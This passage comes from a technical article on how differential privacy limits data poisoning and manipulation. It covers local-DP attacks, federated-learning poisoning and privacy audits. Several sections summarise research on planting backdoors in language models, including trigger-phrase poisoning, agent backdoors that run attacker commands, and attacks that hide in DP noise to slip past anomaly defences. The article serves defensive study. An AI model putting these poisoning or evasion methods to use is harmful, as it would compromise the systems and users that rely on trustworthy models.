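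A user-level guarantee still applies to each account rather than each person. If one person runs *a* accounts, each limited to *m* readings, the ceiling on their influence is *a* × *m* × ε.

The council can respond with more noise or with stricter identity checks. Suppose an account costs a faker £2 to set up, and the faker has £100. To keep fifty accounts from more than doubling any probability, the council needs an ε of ln(2)/50, or 0.014, which means noise of scale 72. If it instead posts a code to each address before opening an account, and this raises the faker's cost to £20, the faker can afford only five accounts, and noise of scale 7.2 is enough. Making accounts ten times as expensive therefore limits the faker as much as adding ten times the noise, without making the count less accurate. Xiang and colleagues assume that attackers can't impersonate other users, and anyone who relies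 on such a result has to ensure that this is true.

### False records that stay in the data

If the council publishes a new count every week with fresh noise, a false report that stays on its register affects every count. Whatever the earlier counts were, k false reports can change the probability of any result for the next count by a factor of at most e^(kε). These factors multiply over T weeks, so the probability of any outcome that depends on all T counts can change by a factor of at most e^(kTε). A false report that the council removes after three weeks directly affects only those three counts.

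At ε = 0.1, the ceiling for five false reports a week is 0.5 for one week's figure and 26 for a year's figures. Suppose there are 400 genuine reports every week, and a fund pays out if the average of the 52 weekly figures is above 404. The chance of a payout is about 2% with honest data and about 70% with five false reports added each week. For a single week's figure, the false reports raise the chance of exceeding 404 only from 34% to 55%. Averaging over the year cancels most of the noise but leaves the effect of the false reports, as in the ministry's average over a hundred towns.

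Accepting a small δ slows the growth with T but not with k. The council does better to compute one noisy figure a year and repeat it every week, which keeps the ceiling at 0.5.

The ε that a developer quotes for DP-SGD normally covers all the steps of one training run. If the developer retrains every month on the same archive, the ceiling is kε for each model but 12kε for a decision that draws on twelve of them. Xiang and colleagues point out that for several methods of private learning with dishonest participants, the privacy guarantee covers only a single training step. At ε = 0.1 per step, simple addition over 1,000 steps gives a total ε of 100.

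### Steps outside the mechanism

Post-processing does not weaken the guarantee because it uses only the published output. Anything staff do with the raw records, before or after adding noise, needs its own analysis, even if it is meant to stop manipulation.

Suppose the council suspects organised campaigns, so it discards all reports from any street with more than ten. If a street has exactly ten genuine reports, a single false one causes all of them to be discarded, and the council's count falls from 400 to 390. With noise of scale 10, this can change a probability by a factor of e, or 2.72, instead of the advertised 1.105. Counting at most ten reports per street would have preserved the 1.105 limit, because one extra report then changes the total by at most 1.

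Rescaling can weaken the guarantee far more. The council might divide every damage claim by the largest one, so that each lies between 0 and 1, and then add noise for a sensitivity of 1. If 400 households each claim £10,000, the total is 400. One false claim of £1 million shrinks every genuine claim to 0.01, and the total drops to 5. The real ε is then at least 39.5 instead of 0.1. The council can avoid this by capping claims at £50,000 and dividing by that fixed amount.

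Tuning is harder to spot. An analyst who wants an accurate figure might draw the noise 100 times and publish the result closest to the exact count. Each of the 100 figures satisfies the guarantee on its own, but the published one is within half a unit of the exact count 99.3% of the time, so one false report almost always moves the rounded figure from 400 to 401. A developer who trains many private models and keeps the one that scores best on the sensitive data makes the same kind of mistake. The developer could instead choose using public data, or use a private selection procedure such as the exponential mechanism and include every run in the total ε.

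### When users add their own noise

In most of the examples so far, the council has seen the true reports and added the noise itself. Under *local* differential privacy, each user's device randomises its answer before sending it, so users don't need to trust the collector. Google has collected Chrome users' homepages this way, and Microsoft statistics on application use in Windows 10, according to *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*. A dishonest user can skip the randomisation and send any message.

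Take a region with a million households, 100,000 of them flooded, and randomised response at ε = 0.1. Each device sends the true answer with probability 52.5% and the opposite answer otherwise. If no home had flooded, the analyst would expect about 475,000 "yes" messages. With 100,000 flooded homes, the expected number rises by only about 5,000. To recover the number of flooded homes, the analyst multiplies the excess by

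(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 20.02 at ε = 0.1. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2021), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, trace the weakness of local protocols to this rescaling. It is needed to undo the noise, but it also means that turning one "no" message into a "yes" adds 20 flooded homes to the estimate.

Suppose 1,000 households with dry homes want to inflate the figure. If they lie about the damage but let their devices randomise the lie, the estimate rises by 1,000 on average, as it would if they lied to a trusted council. If they bypass the randomiser and always send "yes", it rises by about 10,500. The average rise per household is 10.5 instead of 20 because nearly half of them would have sent "yes" anyway.

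In *On robustness and local differential privacy*, Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) study the first kind of lie, where false data enters before randomisation. For the estimation problems they consider, they find that stronger privacy does not increase the error that false data causes. Their result doesn't extend to users who tamper with the messages themselves.

The k-epsilon ceiling doesn't cover tampered devices either. It compares the messages an honest device would send for two different true answers, and a device that always sends "yes" doesn't behave like an honest device for any answer. With randomised response, some protection remains because an honest device sends each possible message with a probability of at least 47.5%. One tampered message can therefore multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.1, compared with 1.105 for a false answer that passes through the randomiser. But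 tampering can reduce the probability of an outcome to zero, since that household's device can no longer send "no".

The next table shows how the problem depends on ε, again for a million households.

| ε | Scaling factor | Average rise per dry household that always sends "yes" | Standard deviation of the honest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 10,000 |
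| 1 | 2.16 | 1.58 | 960 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 235 |

Without a trusted council, lowering ε gives each tampered message more weight, whereas with one it tightens the limit on a manipulator. To raise the estimated share of flooded homes from 10% to 60%, the manipulator needs to control about 32% of all households at ε = 1, 4.8% at ε = 0.1 and 0.5% at ε = 0.01.

The ordinary noise grows too, so a small attack may not stand out. At ε = 0.1, moving the estimate by one standard deviation takes about 950 dishonest households. Surveying more people shrinks the noise as a share of the population but doesn't help against a manipulator who controls a fixed percentage of the respondents.

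### Why better analysis cannot fix it

Cheu and colleagues prove that, for yes/no questions, no protocol can be much harder to manipulate than randomised response if each device sends one message and has no further exchanges with the server.

The proof uses the fact that any such randomiser, at δ = 0, acts as if it chooses between two message distributions, one for "yes" and one for "no". With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 52.5% at ε = 0.1, it picks the one that matches the true answer. A dishonest device can pick the "yes" distribution every time. The combined messages then look like those from an honest population with a larger share of flooded homes, so no calculation on the messages can distinguish the two situations.

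The formal attack uses, on average, only half the dishonest users it is allowed, so that their number stays within a fixed limit. If 1% of households are dishonest and ε is 0.1, the attack makes a region where 50% of homes flooded look like one where 55% flooded and every household was honest. The probability of any outcome differs by at most about 10 percentage points between the two sets of messages, so the analyst can't reliably tell them apart. Against ordinary randomised response, an attacker who uses the full 1% shifts the estimate by about ten points instead of five.

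Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. When users choose among d categories, an attacker who controls m of n users can distort the estimated shares by about m√d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. If those users only submit false answers through the randomiser, the distortion is at most about m/n. The 2019 version of the paper already attributed the weakness to both a high level of privacy and a large set of possible inputs.

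Cheu and colleagues tested two protocols with 200,000 simulated users at ε = 1. In both, each user has a random list of plus and minus signs, one per category, and reports a randomised version of the sign for their own category. One protocol draws the list publicly, so the user sends a single bit. In the other, the user draws the list and sends it to the analyst with the randomised sign. The two are equally accurate when everyone is honest, but they fail at very different fractions of dishonest users, where failure means that the errors in the estimated category shares add up to at least 0.5.

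| Categories | Dishonest share needed, public list | Dishonest share needed, user's own list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 18% | about 7% |
| 8 | about 12% | about 3% |
| 16 | about 8% | under 2% |
| 32 | about 5% | far below 1% |

A designer who compares protocols only by their accuracy on honest data would see no reason to prefer the first. Cao, Jia and Gong independently studied attacks on local protocols at about the same time, in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*. Researchers have since studied more complex data, and *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) covers networks that change over time.

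### Forcing users to follow the procedure

Limiting each user to one bit reduces an attacker's choices but leaves the scaling factor in place. Cheu and colleagues discuss cryptographic protocols that can prove a device drew its random answer correctly, and specially made scratch cards that can do the same on paper. With these stronger remedies, dishonest users can only lie about their data. The cryptographic versions require some exchange between user and server, and the estimate remains as noisy as any other estimate made under local differential privacy.

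Multiparty computation lets users jointly run the central mechanism on encrypted data, so nobody sees the individual reports. The result is as accurate as with central noise, and attackers can only submit false inputs. Cheu and colleagues say the known protocols are slow for large networks, depend on a server that follows the rules, or tend to leak intermediate results.

*Shuffling* is a compromise. Each user adds a little noise, and a trusted service mixes all the messages so that the analyst can't tell who sent which. The anonymity gives more privacy, so in some protocols the analyst needs to scale each message by a factor of only about 1. But it also prevents the analyst from seeing that one user has sent a thousand messages, which is possible in local protocols because messages carry identities. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP*,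 show that in one efficient counting protocol, a single attacker can send a number of false messages proportional to the population's size without detection.

Some protocols fix the number of messages each user sends. The analyst can then tell when the total is too high, but can't identify the false messages or recover the true count, so a saboteur still succeeds. Running the protocol twice and excluding anyone who misbehaves the first time doesn't stop attackers who wait for the second run.

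Wang, Luo and colleagues propose arranging the users in a binary tree. Every group in the tree runs the protocol separately, and the analyst compares each group's result with the sum of the results for its two halves. If the two differ too much, the analyst discards the larger group's result and uses the halves' results instead. For a count, one attacker can then cause an error of order (log n)³, and k attackers can cause about k times that.

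This is a large improvement on an unlimited error, although (log n)³ is about 2,600 for a million users, ignoring constant factors. The defence also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, because honest users must add extra noise to replace what the attackers leave out. If half the users might withhold their noise, the rest must double theirs to preserve privacy.

### Who clips and who adds noise in federated learning

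In federated learning, either the users' devices, called clients, or the server can clip the updates and add the noise. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that noise added by the clients has the same effect as noise added directly to their average. This holds only if the clients add the noise, and a dishonest client can skip that step, so the choice between clients and server matters a great deal.

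| Arrangement | Who clips | Who adds noise | What limits a dishonest client's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise, clipping by the server | Server | Server | Clipping and noise |
| Central noise, robust averaging | Client | Server | The averaging rule |
| Local noise | Client | Client | Only the server's checks, if any |

With 20 clients and a clipping length of 1, an honest client can contribute at most 0.05 to the length of the average update. A client that skips clipping and sends an update of length 100 contributes 5. If the server does the clipping, as in the user-level certificates by Xie and colleagues, that client is also limited to 0.05.

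Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attacks on a system where clients do their own clipping and add their own noise. Two of the 20 clients tried to make the shared model as inaccurate as possible, either applying the required clipping and noise or skipping both. The table gives error rates for the simpler of the two main attacks, on a version of DP-SGD that each client runs locally. Each task has ten classes, so random guessing has an error rate of 90%.

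| Task | No attack | Attack with clipping and noise | Attack without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5.2% | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 22.4% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | 36.8% | 60.6% | 90.0% |

The attack succeeded even when the dishonest clients applied the noise, which is unsurprising because the guarantee protected only single images, at an ε of 13 for the first two tasks and 85 for the third. Two clients held about 6,000 of the 60,000 digit images, so the ε for all their images together was about 6,000 × 13, or 78,000. These results show how little a record-level guarantee limits a whole client, but they don't test user-level privacy.

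The researchers then added two *robust aggregation* rules. Multi-Krum averages only the updates that lie closest to the others, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each model weight. With 15% of clients dishonest, Multi-Krum stopped most of the basic attacks on the clothing task. An attack designed around the rules was much more effective with the same share of dishonest clients, raising the error above 60% in many Multi-Krum tests and to as much as 90% on digits with the trimmed mean. But it assumes that the dishonest clients can intercept everyone else's updates.

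More local noise made the models easier to attack. At an ε of about 0.75, controlling 5–10% of clients was enough for highly effective attacks on two of the three training methods, even with robust aggregation. Recovery may also be difficult, because clients who have used up their privacy budget on a failed model can't readily take part in training a replacement.

### Local noise as a hiding place

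Noise from honest clients can also help attackers avoid detection. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor attacks against six defences that inspect clients' updates for anything unusual. In each round, 30 of 120 clients trained locally with record-level DP-SGD, and six of the 30 were dishonest. Some attackers added the required noise, others skipped it, and a third group coordinated their updates so that each looked noisy but their combined effect remained strong. The table shows how often the backdoor worked against three of the defences on handwritten digits at ε = 5.

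| Defence | Noise added | Noise skipped | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Attackers who skipped the noise stood out against the honest clients' scattered updates. The Flame defence kept only 2% of these attackers' updates, compared with 70% of the honest ones. Against the coordinated attack, it kept 92% of the malicious updates but only 44% of the honest ones. Averaged over all datasets and defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it.

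The disguise depended on having enough noise to imitate. With less noise, at ε = 10 on the digits task, the coordinated attack's success rate fell below 15% against three of the six defences. The attack also needed several participants. With only two attackers, the MESAS defence held the success rate to 4%.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried adding central noise at the server. Increasing it cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, close to guessing. The test was harsh because the server's noise came on top of noise that honest clients had already added. The researchers acknowledge that with central noise alone, attackers would have no client noise to imitate. However, relying on central noise alone requires users to trust the server, which local noise was meant to avoid.

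### Central noise with robust averaging

Replacing a plain average with a robust rule doesn't automatically make central noise safer. A median can depend on a single client's message, just as it depended on one household's reading when half the homes were dry. With 101 clients, the server might have to add about 100 times as much noise to the median as to the average.

Xiang and colleagues reduce the noise needed by mixing each client's message with the noisy result of the previous round before applying the robust rule. That result is already public and is the same for every client. If it makes up 90% of the mixture, one client's new message has a tenth of its former influence, and the server needs a tenth of the noise. However, the mixing also makes the model respond more slowly to honest clients.

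The privacy guarantee compares datasets that differ in one honest client's data while the dishonest clients' strategy stays the same. It therefore protects honest clients' privacy whatever the dishonest clients send, but it does not limit how much damage they can do. Bounding that damage requires a separate analysis.

That analysis gives a minimum error for any such method. Let f of the n clients be dishonest, let G measure how much the honest clients' gradients differ, and let d be the number of model weights. Ignoring constants, the expected squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at the best model, is at least

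(f/n) · G² + (1 + f/n) · d · G² · ln(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²).

The second term is mainly the error that privacy adds, and it falls by a factor of 100 when the number of clients rises tenfold and the share of dishonest clients stays the same. If 10% of clients are dishonest, the first term equals 0.1G² regardless of the number of clients or the value of ε.

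## How the ceiling compares with real attacks

The ceiling is most useful when kε is about 1 or less. Real systems stay in that range only if their operators choose a small ε and attackers can change only a few records.

### The privacy levels in use

*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted, collects the values that organisations publish. The table gives a selection, together with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The last column is 1/ε, rounded down.

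| Release | One record | ε | δ | Most records with kε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, one-off figures on Russian editors | One editor's month on one project in one country | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | One user | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | One user's day | 0.72 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Google, VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens of text | 2.0 | 1.1 in 10 billion | 0 |
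| US Census Bureau, OnTheMap | One person | 8.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | One birth | 9.98 | 0 | 0 |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | One user's month, for one analyst | 34.9 | 7 in a billion | 0 |

Five colluding users could multiply the chance of any result in the broadband data by at most 2.7, which is a meaningful limit on a small group. In the last four rows, the limit for a single record is higher than that.

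An ε is hard to interpret without its unit, as *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) also notes. LinkedIn's ε is 0.15 for a single analyst query and 34.9 for all the queries an analyst may send in a month. A Wikimedia reader who returns on ten days supplies ten records, with a combined ε of 7.2. Apple's ε ranges from 2 to 16 per user per day, but each device adds its own noise, so the ceiling doesn't cover a user who tampers with the device.

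Published ε values can also be wrong. The technical paper on a release of smart-meter data by the energy company OhmConnect gives an ε of 0.843. Ted recalculated it with the correct formula for random sampling and got 4.72. At that value, one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 112, rather than 2.3.

The US Census Bureau's guarantee for the 2020 redistricting data has a ρ of 2.63 for replacing one person's record, where ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. If we treat the noise as Gaussian, one altered record can shift the z-score of an outcome by up to √(2 × 2.63), or 2.29, which is enough to raise the outcome's probability from 1% to about 49%. Only an outcome that combined many of the published figures could move this much, because this ρ covers all of them together.

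Large values of ε are common. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research. Ted, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, points out that at ε = 7, someone who is 10% confident of a fact about a person could become more than 99% sure of it. At the same ε, one false record could raise the chance of an output from 10% to 99.9%. Researchers who fine-tune language models privately choose similar values. The experiments in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) use 8 and 16 for each sequence of text.

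A public register of deployments may make these choices easier to compare. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced the register, which NIST has proposed to host.

### How many records an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch without differential privacy, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

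The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

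The ceiling likewise depends on the number of false records, not their share of the data. With 250 false records, ε must be at most 0.004 to keep kε at or below 1. This is 1/25 of the smallest value in the table and 1/500 of VaultGemma's.

A defender could accept a weaker guarantee, such as keeping an unlikely outcome from becoming more likely than not. Against 250 manipulated records, this requires an ε of at most about 0.016 if the outcome would otherwise have a 1% chance, or about 0.052 if it would have a one-in-a-million chance. Every release in the table has an ε above both values.

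An ε of 0.004 is practical for a simple statistic about many people. Laplace noise with a scale of 250 has a standard deviation of 354, which is about 0.01% of a national count of three million flooded homes. Trained models are harder, because noise strong enough to hide 250 examples that all push the same way tends to obscure what the model should learn.

VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, covers far fewer than 250 documents. The planted documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). A document of that length would usually overlap two or three of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences, so 250 of them would count as about 660 records and the ceiling would be 1,320. Once δ is included, the chain formula gives no limit for 13 or more sequences, or about five documents. Google's training mixture could also repeat a document up to seven times, and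 the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records.

Analysing the training steps directly, using only VaultGemma's training settings, can't rule out a backdoor planted with 250 documents. The settings imply that each sequence entered training about four times. If 660 planted sequences all pushed in the same direction at the full clipping length, their total push would be about 14 times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Real documents might push much less consistently.

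Even this level of privacy made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma scored 39% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, while a non-private Gemma model of similar size scored 61%. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the scores were 11% and 40%. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorised training text and found none, but did not test it against poisoning.

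### Is 250 the right number?

Later experiments support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No attack succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

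Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data and whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied both questions with a backdoor that makes a software agent run an attacker's command. They planted documents only in the first stage of training and used clean data in every later stage. They tested four-billion-parameter agents with 32 attempts at each prompt. An agent trained with 2,500 planted documents ran the command at least once on 1.4% of the prompts, and one trained with 200 times as many did so on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but this behaviour clearly needs far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

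Other attacks need fewer poisoned examples. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with 67 poisoned reviews out of 67,349, and 17% of the time on average with six, though the results with six varied widely between runs.

An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compares different sets of poisoned examples with the same number of examples, trigger, clean data and model. Success ranged from 3% to 80%. A count obtained with randomly chosen poison therefore shows how many examples are enough for an ordinary attacker, but a skilled one may need fewer. No theorem guarantees that a defender who treats 250 documents as the minimum an attack needs can safely tolerate 200 suspicious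 ones.

### Why private training resists more than the theorem promises

Private training often stops these attacks, even though the ceiling is far too high to exclude them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) gave an early explanation. The researchers compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples during training and found that the poisoned gradients were usually longer and pointed in different directions. DP-SGD should therefore weaken many kinds of poison without having to identify them. They called this approach *gradient shaping*.

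One test used a model that distinguishes pictures of dresses from pictures of coats. One attack added examples with flipped labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean data. This lowered accuracy by 2.8% relative to the clean model, and clipping reduced the drop to 1.1%. Adding noise as well did not help. Clipping alone provides no differential privacy, so the k-epsilon ceiling can't explain this benefit.

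Clipping also failed when Hong and colleagues used optimisation to choose the poison, a stronger attack that they considered unrealistic. This attack lowered accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with tight clipping. In attacks on single test images, DP-SGD prevented misclassification when the attacker planted one example, and attackers who planted several needed more of them to succeed than they did without DP-SGD.

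Waheed and colleagues tested private training on a much larger model in their film-review experiment. The trigger was a rare word inserted at random into a review. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

| Poisoned reviews | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
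| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Ordinary accuracy was at most 2.0 percentage points lower at ε = 8, and at most 7.6 points lower at ε = 1, than the 95.8% reached by a model trained on clean data without privacy. Accepting this loss is worthwhile for the defender when 67 reviews are poisoned but achieves nothing when 3,367 are.

Waheed and colleagues write that this pattern follows the group-privacy bound, because protection fades as the number of poisoned records grows. The bound does predict that trend, but the model resisted far more poisoned records than the bound guarantees. At ε = 1, the ceiling allows four records to raise a success rate of 2% to more than half, and at ε = 8 it allows one record to do so, yet the model withstood 67. An eightfold difference in ε also barely changed the results, although it changes the ceiling eightfold. Something other than the size of ε must account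 for most of the resistance. Clipping is a plausible explanation because both models used it.

A typical attack falls so far short of the limit partly because the proof allows every poisoned gradient to have the full clipping length and point the same way at every step. In practice, an example's gradient shrinks once the model has learned that example. Hong and colleagues saw this in a backdoor test, where the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones at first but relatively small by the end.

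The proof also covers the most fragile dataset possible, in which no clean record counteracts the manipulated ones, whereas an ordinary training set contains thousands of examples that pull the model towards correct answers. Finally, the ceiling applies to whichever set of outputs changes most, including sets defined by tiny differences in the model's weights. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to move the model much further than one who only wants a detectable change.

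ONION, a simpler defence, did better against large numbers of poisoned reviews. By deleting words that a language model flags as out of place, it kept the attack's success rate to about 8% or less with either six or 3,367 poisoned reviews, and lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. Unlike DP-SGD, ONION has to recognise the trigger to remove it, so a trigger made of ordinary words could defeat it.

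### What a failed attack proves

All of these tests measure resistance to particular attacks. They don't show that a better attack would fail, and past research gives good reason to expect one. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that an ordinary backdoor had little effect on training with clipped gradients, even when no noise was added. That result alone could have made clipping look like a strong defence.

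They then designed an attack to withstand clipping. Clipping limits the length of a gradient but not its direction, so they looked for the direction in which the clean data varied least. A small push in that direction stands out from the usual variation between training runs. The attack let them tell poisoned models from clean ones every time when training used no noise and a fixed starting point.

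In federated learning, too, several papers had recommended differential privacy against backdoors until Li and colleagues built an attack that hides in the noise that differential privacy adds. *Pick Your Poison* found that tests that choose poisoned examples at random also miss the strongest sets.

A measured success rate helps a defender estimate the risk from attackers who use known methods, and a fall from 99% to 2% is valuable for that purpose. The measured rate can't replace a proof when the attacker has time to study the defence. But at the ε values in use, the proof covers so few records that most of the observed protection is not guaranteed.

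### Turning the ceiling into a test

If planted records shift an outcome more than a claimed ε permits, the claim must be false. Suppose k planted records raise the probability of some event from p₀ to p₁. When δ is zero, the ceiling requires p₁ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k.

For example, suppose a prediction appears in 1% of training runs on clean data and in 50% of runs after someone plants eight records. Then ε is at least ln(50)/8, or 0.49. A developer who advertised ε = 0.3 would be wrong, because eight records could then raise the 1% chance to at most 11%. If the tester replaced eight records and the developer quotes ε for adding or removing one, each replacement counts as two changes, so k is 16 and the test shows only that ε is at least 0.24.

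When p₁ is above one half, applying both limits to each single-record change gives a stronger test. If the eight records had raised the chance from 1% to 99%, the simple formula would give a minimum ε of 0.57. But going from 1% to 50% in four changes requires an ε of at least 0.98, as does going from 50% to 99% in the other four, so the true minimum is 0.98.

Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into a practical audit. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data to choose the event that best separates the two groups. They then trained another 500 of each to estimate the event's probability in each group. To allow for chance, they took a low estimate of the larger probability and a high estimate of the smaller one, and divided the logarithm of their ratio by k. With 500 runs on each dataset, observed rates of 1% and 50% would give a lower bound on ε of about 0.34 at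 99% confidence, compared with 0.49 if the observed rates were used directly.

Planting more records makes the difference between poisoned and clean runs easier to see, but the audit's lower bound on ε is divided by k, the number of planted records. Even if all 500 poisoned runs produce the event and none of 500 clean runs do, the bound can be no higher than 4.54/k, which is 0.57 for eight records. The researchers tried one, two, four and eight planted records and kept the best result. Dividing by k also makes an attack with 250 records a poor audit, since raising a 1% chance to 50% would show only that ε is at least 0.016.

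The next table gives their results for a small neural network trained with a clipping length of 1 to tell T-shirts from trousers. A "fixed start" means every run began from the same initial weights.

| Proved ε | Measured minimum, fixed start | Measured minimum, usual random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |

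At the time, nobody knew how much of the gap came from weak attacks and how much from a loose bound. Jagielski and colleagues noted that refinements to the theory had already lowered the provable ε by a factor of more than 1,000, and that their measurements ruled out another improvement of that size.

Later audits showed that much of the gap came from the attacks. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), Nasr and colleagues carried out the first tight audit of DP-SGD with access to the model's internals. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says that the attacker in this early setting may choose a record's gradients directly. It also says that audits now come within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions.

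In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) came close to the ceiling without seeing inside the model. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial weights, so they chose the weights that made one record's influence easiest to detect. With 1,000 training records and a proved ε of 10, they measured an ε of at least 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 photographs. On the full datasets, the figures were 6.48 and 4.96.

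These results mean that, in the worst case, one record can have nearly as much influence as the proved ε permits. The bound kε is less accurate for 250 records, because with Gaussian noise, multiplying the one-record ε by 250 overstates the combined effect.

Training a thousand models is impractical for a large system, so researchers have developed audits that need only one training run. As *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains, the auditor prepares many special examples, called canaries, and includes a random selection of them in training. The auditor then uses the finished model to guess which canaries were included. The number of correct guesses gives a lower limit on ε, usually a weaker one than repeated training would give.

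One-run audits are still too weak to check a strong guarantee. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) compares four kinds of canary on an image classifier. At a proved ε of 1, all four gave lower limits on ε close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs. A low result therefore doesn't confirm the guarantee, because a developer who claimed ε = 1 but had made a mistake in the code might also get one.
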